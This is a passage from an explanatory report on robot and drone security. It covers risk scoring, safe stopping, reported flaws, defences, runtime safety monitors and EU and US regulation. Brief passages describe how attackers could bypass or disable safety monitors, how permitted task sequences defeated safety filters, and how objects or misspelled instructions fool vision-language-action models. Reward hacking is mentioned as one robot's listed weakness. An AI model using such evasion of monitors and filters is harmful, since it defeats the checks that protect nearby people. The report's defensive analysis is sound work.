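2. **Remove attacks that don't apply.** A robot without a microphone, for example, can't receive hidden voice commands.
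3. **Rate each defence against each attack.** Its effective coverage is its power against the attack multiplied by how fully the maker has installed it. Both use steps of 0.25, from 0 to 1.
4. **Combine the defences.** Total coverage of an attack is 1 minus the product of (1 minus each effective coverage).
5. **Average the attacks.** The final score is the average of the total coverages, with more severe attacks counting for more.

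Take a robot that faces only two attacks. Attack A is a forged command with a likelihood of 0.5 and an impact of 0.8, so its severity is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. The maker has half-installed a message check with a power of 0.75, which gives an effective coverage of 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. It has also fully installed an intrusion alarm with a power of 0.50, which gives 0.50. Total coverage of attack A is

1 − (1 − 0.375) × (1 − 0.50) = 0.6875.

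Attack B has a severity of 0.20 and no defence, so its coverage is 0. The robot's score is

(0.40 × 0.6875 + 0.20 × 0) / (0.40 + 0.20) = 45.8%.

The likelihood estimates behind the score come partly from public vulnerability records, which miss many robot flaws, and partly from experts' judgement. A score of 45.8% therefore doesn't mean that the robot would stop 45.8% of real attacks.

### Digit, the G1 and Pepper

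The researchers applied RISK-MAP to three humanoids: Agility Robotics' Digit, Unitree's G1 EDU and SoftBank's Pepper.

| Robot | Score | Listed strength | Listed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 79.5% ± 3.2 | Decision-making | Reward hacking; interference with the timing of its software |
| G1 EDU | 48.9% ± 4.1 | Application layer | Unauthorised use of its programming interface; tampering with settings; attacks on its AI models |
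| Pepper | 39.9% ± 2.8 | Application layer | Replayed messages; denial of service; memory errors |

The team produced the margins by repeating the calculation 1,000 times, randomly changing the inputs by up to 25%. Random errors in hundreds of ratings largely cancel out, so narrow margins are expected. The margins do not account for an error that pushes many ratings the same way, such as believing a maker's description of its own defences.

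That matters because the ratings came from public datasheets, official documents and an assumed standard use, not from tests on the three robots. For example, weeks after the review listed the G1's application layer as a strength, Makris and Finisterre published UniPwn, their attack that gains root control of the robot over Bluetooth. A document can accurately describe a robot's setup messages as encrypted but omit that every robot has the same key.

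The review lists unauthorised use of the programming interface among the G1's weaknesses, which is close to what happened. But that weakness belongs to the application layer, which the review also calls a strength. The apparent contradiction arises because RISK-MAP rates a layer highly if its defences help against attacks anywhere on the robot, even if the layer itself is easy to attack.

Pepper's result has the same problem. The review lists Pepper's application layer as a strength, but also cites Giaretta and colleagues' finding that anyone on the network could use the robot's programming interface without a password. In tests on real robots, they also intercepted the owner's login, used it to enter the robot's computer, and then gained full control as root with a default password printed in the manual. Owners had no simple tool to change that password. An analyst could have found the password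 by reading the manual, but it took a test to show that the rest of the attack worked.

### When the defences fail together

RISK-MAP assumes that defences work independently, so each stops its usual share of the attacks that get past the others. In the two-attack example, the message check and the alarm might run on the same computer, where an attacker with root access could switch off both. If the check never stops an attack that the alarm misses, total coverage of attack A is only 0.50, and the robot's score falls from 45.8% to 33.3%.

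The assumption that defences work independently has a larger effect when a robot has many weak ones. Ten fully installed defences that each stop a quarter of attacks would give total coverage of 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. If they all stop the same quarter, the real coverage is 25%.

Averaging can also hide a gap in a robot's defences. Suppose a robot faces 39 equally severe attacks, stops 38 completely and has no defence against the last. It scores 97.4%, but an attacker who knows about the gap can exploit it every time. An attack tree would make the gap obvious. The average also depends on how the researchers divide the attacks, because splitting one attack into two entries can double its weight.

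### Attacks that cascade between layers

The review also examines how an attack in one layer can spread to others. In one example, an attacker uses a debugging port to replace software in the hardware layer, without having to break into the network. The altered software makes the robot miscalculate its position or posture, and the decision-making layer then selects the wrong action.

To score such a chain, the researchers estimate how easily trouble can pass from one layer to the next. They give the robot's design a weight of 0.6 and evidence from real cases a weight of 0.4, then subtract the share that existing protections block. If the design rates 0.8, the evidence 0.5 and the protections block a quarter, the strength of the link is

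(0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5) × (1 − 0.25) = 0.51.

If the next link has a strength of 0.6, the chain's strength is 0.51 × 0.6, or about 0.31. The researchers multiply this by the weight of the attack and by the share of the danger that each layer's defences leave uncovered. The result ranks the chains but is not the probability of a break-in.

Digit, which has the best overall score, has a chain rated 0.113 that runs from data processing through decision-making to applications. Pepper has the worst overall score, and the review gives 0.078 for a chain that runs from sensing through data processing to decision-making. Digit's chain passes through the layer that the review calls Digit's strength, so a buyer who looked only at the 79.5% would miss it.

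The team found that short chains were more dangerous than long ones, but its formula guarantees much of this result. Each extra link multiplies the score by at most 1, so adding links can never raise it. A patient attacker might still prefer a long chain if nobody is watching it.

The finding that similar attack chains appear in all three robots is more useful. Many of these attacks move from sensing to data processing to decision-making. The researchers recommend concentrating protection where these layers meet, since a check there could interrupt attacks that started in different places.

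### What the scores are good for

The researchers warn against using RISK-MAP to rank robots with different abilities. A robot can score higher simply because it lacks the parts an attacker would use. In the two-attack example, removing the part that attack B targets would raise the score from 45.8% to 68.75%, although the robot would be no better protected against forged commands. The method can't adjust for this. Digit, the G1 and Pepper differ greatly in what they do, so the gap of almost 40 points between Digit and Pepper is weak evidence that Digit is harder to hack. The researchers also didn't test whether robots with higher scores suffer fewer successful attacks.

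RISK-MAP is more useful for comparing improvements to one robot. Suppose the maker in the example must choose between finishing the installation of the message check and adding a defence that covers half of attack B. Finishing the check would raise the score to 58.3%, while defending against attack B would raise it to 62.5%, even though attack B is only half as severe. The maker can then vary the uncertain ratings to see whether the choice changes. If it does, testing the two defences on a real robot would be a better use of time than refining the score.

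## Which defences work on a machine that cannot simply stop?

A factory machine usually becomes harmless when someone cuts its power, but a two-legged robot falls over and a drone with several rotors drops. From 50 metres up, the drone would hit the ground after about three seconds at roughly 110 kilometres an hour, ignoring air resistance. Both machines have to keep working to stop safely, so switching off a hacked one can hurt people nearby.

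### How long a humanoid takes to stop

In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens (2026) studied this problem by building a standard factory stop system around a Unitree G1. A light curtain, a row of invisible beams, detects anyone who enters the work area. A safety controller then sends a stop order by radio, and the G1's own software brings the robot to a balanced standstill.

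| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| The light curtain detects a person | 11 ms |
| The safety controller reads the signal | 4–10 ms |
| The safety controller runs its program | 15–40 ms |
| The radio link delivers the order | 30–39 ms, or up to 192 ms if the link fails |
| The robot's software receives the order | 5–20 ms |
| The robot comes to a standstill | 300–1,000 ms |

The longest normal times add up to about 1.1 seconds, or almost 1.3 seconds if the link fails. The safety standard assumes that people walk at 1.6 metres a second, so someone could walk 1.8 to 2 metres before the robot stood still. The work area measured only 3 by 1.5 metres.

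Most of the delay in stopping comes from keeping the robot balanced. A robot with one foot in the air has to put it down before it can stand still, and braking too hard can topple it. An ordinary emergency stop cuts the power with two switches. In a Siemens example that Ding and colleagues cite, those switches fail dangerously about 1.5 times in a billion hours. Nobody has established an equivalent figure for the G1's balancing software.

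A robot should also stop if a stop order can't reach it. The team cut the link in four ways, three times each, and the G1 reached a stable standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. This result is encouraging, but 12 successes in a row don't rule out a failure rate as high as 22%.

### When a stranger can reach the stop

The Vision 60, a four-legged robot from the American company Ghost Robotics, shows that attackers can reach the stop function too. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (July 2026) described three flaws in version 5.5.0 of the robot's control app.

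| Flaw | What an attacker on the robot's local network could do |
|---|---|
| CVE-2026-12989 | Watch the cameras, steer the robot and trigger its emergency stop without a login |
| CVE-2026-12990 | Join the operator's session unnoticed with a modified app |
| CVE-2026-12991 | Disconnect the operator and prevent them from regaining control |

There still seems to be no fix. INCIBE's advisory reported none, and its wording was the same when Modern Robotics & A.I. checked on 4 December. The entry that INCIBE filed for CVE-2026-12991 in the public register could mislead readers, because its link labelled "patch" leads back to the advisory. The entry's optional safety label is blank, although the flaw could stop an operator from halting a moving robot. INCIBE lists no known attacks.

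An older Vision 60 flaw may be exploitable from farther away. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-43059* describes a MAVLink-based control link with no encryption or authentication, which an attacker could use over Wi-Fi or a mobile connection. It lists no fix either.

To protect against someone who replaces the operator's messages with their own, the Vision 60 has to check who sent each order. Stopping when the link fails would not help, because the robot would still be receiving orders.

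Ding and colleagues' stop system numbers its messages and adds a checksum, a short code calculated from the contents. This catches accidental errors, but a skilled attacker on the network might calculate a valid checksum for a false message. Research on humanoids often leaves out this kind of attacker. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most were about physical safety and fewer covered cybersecurity.

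If every stop required a password, a bystander who saw a robot crushing someone's hand would be unable to stop it. A sensible compromise is to let anyone press a stop button on the robot but accept remote stops only from authenticated devices. Restarting should always require an authorised person.

Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* recommends a physical emergency brake that works even when the AI fails. A brake that locked a humanoid's joints in mid-step could make the robot fall, so the idea suits four-legged robots better. Satyress, a Californian company, is developing a four-legged rescue robot with brakes and pin locks that immobilise it after a failure, according to *Terrifying Rescue Robot Comes With Instructions To ‘Kill It’* (2026).

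### Keeping attackers out

It is better to keep an attacker from sending commands at all. Most defences that do this act before the robot moves, so they hardly slow it down, though they require some upkeep from the maker or owner.

A separate key for each robot prevents someone who takes one apart from getting into the others. It would have stopped one Bluetooth key from working against all of Unitree's robots, and one server login from working against every Hookii lawnmower. The maker has to create, record and sometimes replace a key for every unit. Each key must also be limited to its own robot, which Shark's certificates were not.

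With authenticated setup, a robot accepts new Wi-Fi settings only from someone who can prove they are allowed to change them, for example by entering a code printed inside the battery compartment. This blocks strangers within radio range, who could change the settings on Unitree's robots and 16 DJI models. It takes the owner perhaps a minute, though they have to call the maker if they lose the code. Pressing a button on the robot would be weaker proof in a shop, where any customer could do it.

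An ownership check in the cloud would have stopped DJI's vacuum servers and Unitree's key service from giving customers access to robots they didn't own. The check is a quick lookup of the robot's registered owner, and Unitree added one without changing the software on any robot. The manufacturer then has to keep its records correct when people sell, lend or return their robots. This defence probably gives the most protection for the effort, because one change protects a whole fleet, but it doesn't stop someone who has stolen the owner's password.

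Signed software protects against fake updates. The maker signs each update with a secret key, and the robot checks the signature with a matching public key before installing it. If the robot repeats the check whenever it starts, it can also detect a program an attacker has added to its system software. It should also refuse old versions, since an attacker could otherwise reinstall a correctly signed version with a known flaw.

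These checks run while the robot is standing still, so their delay matters little. Protecting the secret key is harder, because it must stay secret for as long as the robots are in use, and anyone who stole it could sign software for all of them. Signing also makes it harder for researchers to run their own programs and for owners to switch off a radio that the maker left on. It does not remove mistakes from the maker's own code, such as the buffer overflow that Laflamme used on the G1, which was in Unitree's official software.

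Authenticated middleware protects the messages inside the robot. When ROS 2's security features are on, each program has a certificate and a signed list of the messages it may send and receive, so a camera program can publish images but not joint commands. This blocks intruders who pose as a sensor or planner. It would also have stopped strangers from using the Go2 flaw that gave Laflamme root access through the middleware.

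This defence can slow a moving robot, because the computer has to check or encrypt every message. The TBRD drone tests showed that an ordinary digital signature can be far too slow for a balance loop. ROS 2 therefore uses slow signatures only when programs connect, then protects each message with a faster shared key. Someone also has to renew the certificates before they expire, or programs may fail to connect. An attacker with root access to the computer can probably still read the keys stored on it.

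Network separation keeps an attack from spreading between a laptop and a robot in either direction. Modern Robotics & A.I. advises households to put smart devices on a separate Wi-Fi network. The owner may then have to switch networks to use the robot's app, and a factory needs someone to maintain the rules for traffic between networks. Separation doesn't block attacks over Bluetooth or a robot's own mobile connection, such as the one in Hookii's lawnmower. But until a fix arrives for the three 2026 flaws in the Vision 60, its operators' main protection is keeping strangers off the robot's Wi-Fi.

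### Checking every command

An attacker may get past all of these defences, and an AI model can give a dangerous command even when no one is attacking it. Runtime assurance limits the harm in both cases by checking commands while the robot runs. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a common design called Simplex, which has a capable learned controller, a simpler controller that engineers have verified, a monitor, and a switch between the two controllers.

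Suppose a robot calculates a new movement every 10 milliseconds. Before each movement, a monitor checks that the robot won't walk too fast, push too hard or come too close to a person. If the movement would break a limit, a simple controller takes over and slows the robot to a balanced standstill. A check that takes 2 milliseconds on the robot leaves 8 for everything else. A check that takes 300 milliseconds on a distant server lasts 30 cycles, so the robot would have to move without an answer or wait and risk losing its balance. A language model that judges plans, as in PROTEA, is even slower.

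A slow check also requires more space. If the robot moves at speed *v*, the check causes a delay *t*, the robot brakes at a rate *a* and the engineers want a spare margin *m*, the simple controller has to take over while the obstacle is still at least

*v* × *t* + *v*² / (2 × *a*) + *m*

away. At 1 metre a second, with braking of 2 metres per second squared and a margin of 20 centimetres, a delay of one 10-millisecond cycle gives 0.01 + 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.46 metres. With a 300-millisecond delay, the distance rises to 0.75 metres. The robot would have to stop for people and furniture that it could otherwise pass safely.

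The location of the monitor matters as much as its speed. Laflamme gained root access to the G1's locomotion computer, so he could probably have switched off a monitor running there. DARKNAVY's researchers sent commands straight to the motors, which would have bypassed a monitor that checked only the planner's output. The monitor is safest on a small, separate computer with no radio, placed just before the motors. The monitor also needs trustworthy sensors, because a false satellite position or a hidden obstacle would mislead it too.

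Some systems correct each command instead of switching to a backup controller. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) explains that correction can make a robot switch rapidly between commands, while Simplex can leave the learned controller in charge only where engineers have shown that the backup can recover. In tests, the paper's Simplex system kept a real mobile robot safe when the researchers introduced faults.

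### A test on a walking humanoid

Li (2026), in *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion*, tested command correction on a G1. The filter adjusted the robot's forward, sideways and turning speeds. It estimated the safety of a state *s* as

*V*(*s*) = min { *h*(*s*), max *V*(*s*′) },

where *h* is the distance to the nearest obstacle minus 1 metre, and *s*′ is the state that follows each speed the robot could choose. *V* is therefore the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it makes the best possible choices from now on. When the proposed speed scored too low, the filter replaced it with a safer one.

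Li placed a blue bin in the robot's path in ten different set-ups and ran each filter before and after retraining it on 157 recordings from the real robot.

| Sensors used by the filter | Collisions before retraining | Collisions after retraining | Goals reached after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Camera | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| LiDAR | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
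| Camera and LiDAR | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The improvement is large, but one collision in ten runs is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 45%. Even with both sensors, the robot's closest approach to the bin's centre averaged 68 centimetres, although Li had trained the filter to keep it a metre from obstacles. The runs included only one kind of obstacle, which did not move.

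Li's filter is also a trained neural network, so it lacks the proof that a verified controller would have. It ran on an external computer with a powerful graphics card. An attacker who jammed the connection to the robot could cut off the filter's corrections, so a commercial robot would need a smaller version on board.

### Taking over in time

A backup controller has to take over while it can still succeed. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict whether a G1 could stop safely from its current position. They recorded the robot picking up and delivering an object, then simulated an emergency stop at many moments in each recording. Stopping was riskiest while the robot picked up or put down the object, when its arms could hit something.

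On five new recordings from the real robot, the network recognised 94.1% of the unsafe moments and raised false alarms at 30.0% of the safe ones. In simulation, a more cautious setting caught over 99% of unsafe moments but wrongly flagged 38% of safe ones. Simulated stops determined which moments counted as safe or unsafe. Sun and colleagues have not yet connected the network to a controller that takes over.

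Sometimes the safest choice is to finish the movement. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) describes a filter for a Unitree Go2 robot dog that had to jump a 25-centimetre gap, and compares it with simpler filters in 1,000 simulated attempts each. With a filter that only avoided danger, the dog rarely completed the jump. With one that aimed for the far side, it often got across but could still fail on landing. The new filter also required the dog to land and stay safe afterwards. It succeeded much more often, and it also worked on a real Go2.

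### Harm made of permitted movements

Limits on speed, force and distance can't separate harmful tasks from harmless ones. In GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, the roboticist George Pappas gives the example of hot water, which a robot can safely pour into a mug but not onto someone's hand. The arm can make the same movement in both cases, and a speed limit would only make it pour more slowly. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that such safety systems mainly prevent collisions and similar dangers and do not check whether a command serves the mission.

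Permitted tasks can also lead to a collision. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Not an Accident* that sequences of individually legitimate tasks could defeat all seven safety filters they tested, including on a real G1 robot. However, they assumed the attacker knew exactly how the filter worked.

A hacked robot can keep sending sound and video while standing still after a safe stop, so its owner also needs a way to disconnect it from every network without cutting the power to its legs.

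## What do laws and standards require?

Many of the defences that would have stopped attacks on robots and drones are cheap, but makers often leave them out. The European Union is responding with rules on how companies design and maintain their products, wherever those products are made. The United States mainly restricts robots and drones made abroad.

### EU rules on design

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers hardware and software that can connect to other devices or networks, so it applies to humanoids, robot vacuums and consumer drones. From 11 December 2027, when its main duties begin, makers will have to sell products without known exploitable flaws, keep out unauthorised users and provide security updates. They will also have to limit each product's "attack surface", a term the law uses. The duties extend to any cloud service from the maker that the product needs to function.

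One duty, in force since 11 September 2026, requires makers to report severe incidents and flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. They have 24 hours to give the first warning, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Matheson's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act* advises importers and distributors to prepare too, which matters for robots whose makers have no office in Europe.

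A flaw counts as actively exploited only after someone has used it in a real attack, according to TechTarget. The hack that made Ecovacs vacuums shout slurs would have triggered a report. UniPwn and UniBLEed, the Bluetooth attacks on Unitree's robots, probably would not have, because the published cases are researchers' demonstrations.

Robots already in use get much less protection. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says products sold before 11 December 2027 are generally exempt from the design duties unless someone substantially modifies them. The reporting duty covers them even after the maker's support ends, but the maker doesn't have to search its old products for flaws. The cut-off applies to each unit, not each model, so a robot first sold in 2028 must comply even if its model was designed in 2024.

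### Robots as machines

A second law, the EU's Machinery Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*), applies from 20 January 2027. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, says the EU wrote it partly to deal with the risks of AI and autonomous mobile machines. It requires control systems to withstand foreseeable malicious interference that could create a hazard. A robot like Ghost Robotics' Vision 60 would have trouble meeting that requirement, because a stranger on the network can trigger its emergency stop.

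The AI Act also has rules for "high-risk" AI, including AI that performs a safety function in a product. In July 2026, the EU postponed those rules and changed how they apply to machines. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the European Commission must write the relevant requirements into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028, so that manufacturers won't need two separate assessments. Until then, a humanoid must meet the general safety rules for machines, but not the AI Act's detailed requirements.

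The amended Act, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), counts an AI system as a safety component if its failure would endanger people's health or safety. It excludes AI used only for purposes such as convenience or quality control. A vision-language-action model (VLA) that controls a heavy robot arm would seem to qualify, while software that only chats with the robot's owner probably would not.

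| Date | What begins to apply in the EU |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | CRA: reporting of exploited flaws and severe incidents |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act: high-risk duties for listed uses, such as some biometric identification |
| 11 December 2027 | CRA: secure design, updates and handling of flaws |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act: high-risk duties for AI in other regulated products; deadline for writing the AI requirements for machines |

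### US rules on origin

Most electronic devices need approval from the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before anyone can import or sell them. Equipment on the FCC's Covered List, a register of security risks, can't get new approval. The list originally named companies such as Huawei. Since December 2025, it has also included whole categories of foreign-made products, according to *Covered List Roundup*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley.

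The FCC (2025) started with drones, adding foreign-made models and their critical components to its Covered List on 22 December 2025. It later exempted toy drones and, until January 2028, drones that the Pentagon has cleared or that count as American under government purchasing rules. Owners can keep flying the drones they have, and shops can still sell models the FCC had already approved.

Two proposals from July 2026 would end some of those sales. One targets nine companies. The FCC suspects eight of them of selling copies of banned equipment and says all eight failed to answer its questions as required. It cites press reports that link several of them to DJI. The other proposal, from the FCC (2026), would stop civilian sales of foreign "military-grade" drones, including some that can fly in swarms.

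Many users think the second proposal is too broad. TechRadar's *98.6% of respondents to the FCC's 'military-grade' drone ban oppose it* reports objections from sheriffs and farmers, and notes that even Skydio, DJI's main American rival, would not fully endorse it. People who respond to such proposals usually have something to lose, so the 98.6% figure doesn't measure public opinion. Timm (2026) also objects in *The “Military-Grade” Drone Ban* that the proposal would cover everyday drones.

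On 28 July 2026, the FCC (2026) also added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to the list. The FCC can't make such additions on its own. It acted on the findings of a group of government agencies, which warned that foreign intelligence services could use the robots' data and that attackers could "remotely commandeer the robots".

According to the law firm Steptoe, the definition covers mobile ground robots that weigh over 4.4 pounds, including their docking station, and have sensors, a network connection and control software. Humanoids and robot dogs are named as examples. Many robot vacuums and lawnmowers also seem to fit, but fixed factory arms do not.

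A robot counts as foreign unless its maker builds it in the United States and American parts make up more than 65% of the cost of its components. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029. If an American company assembled humanoids in the United States from mostly imported motors and batteries, they would count as foreign.

As with drones, the rule blocks only new models. It also does not restrict purchases by the federal government, according to an FCC (2026) fact sheet. A maker can ask the Department of War for an exemption, but must disclose its owners and suppliers and present a plan to manufacture in the United States. Steptoe's list of the required information does not include a security test of the robot.

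The FCC can also waive its rules. In October, it gave Intel a one-year waiver to avoid disrupting chip production, according to Reuters' *FCC grants Intel waiver for foreign-made robotic devices* (2026). Wiley's alert describes the first robotics waiver, apparently the same one, as permission to change the hardware of a robot the FCC had already approved.

### Bills in Congress

Several bills would restrict the government's own use of Chinese robots, which the FCC's rule leaves alone.

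| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Humanoid ROBOT Act, November 2025 (NTD's *Senators Move to Ban Chinese Robots From Federal Government Use*) | Bar federal agencies and their contractors from using humanoids from foreign adversaries |
| American Security Robotics Act, March 2026 (Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton, Schumer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect Americans’ Data from Foreign Adversaries* (2026)) | Bar the federal government from buying or operating ground robots made by foreign adversaries |
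| GUARD Act, June 2026 (House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Obernolte, McClellan Introduce Legislation to Ban Dangerous Chinese Robots* (2026)) | Ban imports of robots that the government finds to be a national security threat |
| House version of the annual defence bill, section 163 (Chen) | Bar the Pentagon from buying, leasing or operating humanoids linked to countries such as China, Russia and Iran |

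The House has passed its defence bill, but a provision in one chamber's version can still change or disappear before the bill becomes law.

In September 2025, the Commerce Department opened a separate inquiry into whether imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security. Such inquiries can lead to tariffs, which raise the price of foreign robots without making them more secure.

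### Standards in China and at ISO

China has a national standard for the security of service robots, GB/T 45502-2025. The "T" marks it as recommended, so a company can ignore it unless a law or a customer's contract makes it binding. Chinese committees are also writing standards for humanoids. For robots used outside the United States, these could matter more than American import rules, since Chinese companies make most of the world's humanoids.

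The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised its main safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in 2025. The new version covers cybersecurity where a breach could make a robot unsafe. But a humanoid falls over if someone cuts its power, so it needs different rules for stopping. A draft standard, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial mobile robots that must balance actively.

ISO standards are voluntary too, but in the EU a maker that follows an officially recognised standard can presume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. EUROGIP notes that no such standard for AI exists yet under the Machinery Regulation, so makers of AI-controlled robots have to work out for themselves how to comply.

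### Would the rules have required a fix?

Three kinds of flaw from research on real robots and models show how differently the two approaches work.

| Flaw | US origin rule | EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| One Bluetooth key shared by all of a maker's robots | No | Yes, for robots first sold from 11 December 2027 |
| A cloud service that doesn't check who owns a robot | No | Yes, from the same date |
| A VLA that an object on the table can fool | No | Unclear until the EU writes its AI requirements for machines |

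The CRA's basic requirements don't explicitly require every robot to have its own key. But Unitree's shared key had been public on X since July 2025, so a new robot that still relied on it would have a known exploitable flaw and little protection against strangers.

The missing ownership check in DJI's vacuum servers would also break the rule on unauthorised access. Old and new vacuums often use the same servers, so a fix for the new ones would probably protect the old ones too. DJI presumably let customers see through the cameras on each other's vacuums by mistake. A law can punish such mistakes and give companies a reason to test for them, but it can't guarantee that companies will find them.

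The vision-language-action model (VLA) is harder to regulate because an attacker can fool it without breaking into anything. The AI Act's cybersecurity article mentions inputs designed to make a model err, and that requirement should reach machines through the rules due in 2028. But researchers have no reliable way to stop such inputs from fooling a VLA. Regulators could more realistically require the robot to stay safe when its model is wrong, for example with a separate monitor that limits speed and force.

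The American rule would not have fixed any of these flaws. It blocks new foreign models, whether or not they are secure, and lets already approved ones stay on sale. An American robot with the same shared key could also be sold.

The FCC's restrictions on new foreign robots could keep a known flaw on the market. Unitree says that only its next generation of hardware can encrypt the link between the G1 and its controller. If the current G1 has FCC approval, shops can keep selling it, but the safer replacement would need an exemption from the Department of War. Security Affairs' *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks* quotes the FCC as allowing software updates for approved robots until at least 1 January 2029. Many of those robots will probably still be in use then, so the FCC should extend that date.

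### When the maker is the threat

The best argument for origin rules is that no design rule can protect an owner from a dishonest maker, because the maker holds the key that signs updates. If a government ordered the maker to add a hidden recording function, the update would carry a valid signature and the robot would install it. Inspecting the robot before sale wouldn't reveal the function, because it wouldn't be there yet.

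China's intelligence law requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work, and Chinese law can also hinder foreign investigations. When the FCC questioned XAG, a Chinese drone maker and the ninth company in the FCC's July proposal, XAG asked for 60 more days on two of the questions, saying it had to check with China's commerce ministry whether it was allowed to answer them. A regulator can't enforce design rules well if a manufacturer needs another government's permission to explain its product.

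The House Select Committee on China says that Chinese robots "contain backdoors that can be hijacked for espionage". The Go1's hidden remote-access service and the G1's regular status reports give grounds for suspicion, but nobody has publicly shown that China used either robot to spy.

The main objection to origin rules is that a product's origin is a poor test of its security. American companies make the Vision 60 and the Shark vacuums, and both had serious flaws. GR00T-N1, a model for humanoids, also comes from an American company, and misspelled instructions could redirect it.

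Origin rules also cost buyers money. In *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (Chan, 2026), Morningstar analyst Kangyuxiao Li says the ban protects American developers from potential price competition but will not materially slow China's humanoid industry. American robot makers have an interest in that protection. For example, the House Select Committee on China lists Agility Robotics among the companies supporting the GUARD Act, and the company's chief executive cited economic concerns as well as safety and national security.

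Design rules apply to all makers and address the mistakes that researchers keep finding, such as shared keys and unsigned updates. But they depend on companies being honest and competent. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), makers can assess most ordinary products themselves, so an inspector may see a robot's flaws only after something has gone wrong.

The cost falls most heavily on small companies. If meeting the rules cost a maker €200,000 for one model, that would add €20 to the cost of each robot at sales of 10,000, but €2,000 at sales of 100. Some small makers might leave the European market, and larger ones might do only what the paperwork requires.

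For a household or an ordinary factory, design rules would probably prevent more harm than bans based on country of origin, because a criminal or a prankster can exploit a shared key wherever the robot was made. A military base has more reason to worry about the maker's government, and should exclude robots from countries it doesn't trust even if the robots pass every test. American rules currently do almost the reverse, because the FCC's ban keeps new foreign robots from families and companies, while the proposed bans on government use still have to pass Congress.

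### Human control of military drones

Neither the CRA nor the AI Act covers products made solely for military use. Limits on autonomous weapons therefore depend on each country's own rules and on agreements between governments.

After Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US administration's name for AI). According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). That phrase is broader than Bessent's and doesn't mention weapons.

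Because the agreement has no written text, neither government can easily accuse the other of breaking it. Even a written promise of human "involvement" could be met by someone who launches a drone with no modem towards a town, although the software may choose the target half an hour later. It could also be met by an operator who approves each target after a two-second glance. A stricter agreement would have to state which decisions a person must make, what that person must be able to see, and whether they must be able to call the drone back.

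Checking compliance would also be difficult. Inspectors can count missiles, but an army could change a drone's software after the inspectors leave. Russia and Ukraine, which have done the most to bring such drones into combat, did not take part in the talks.
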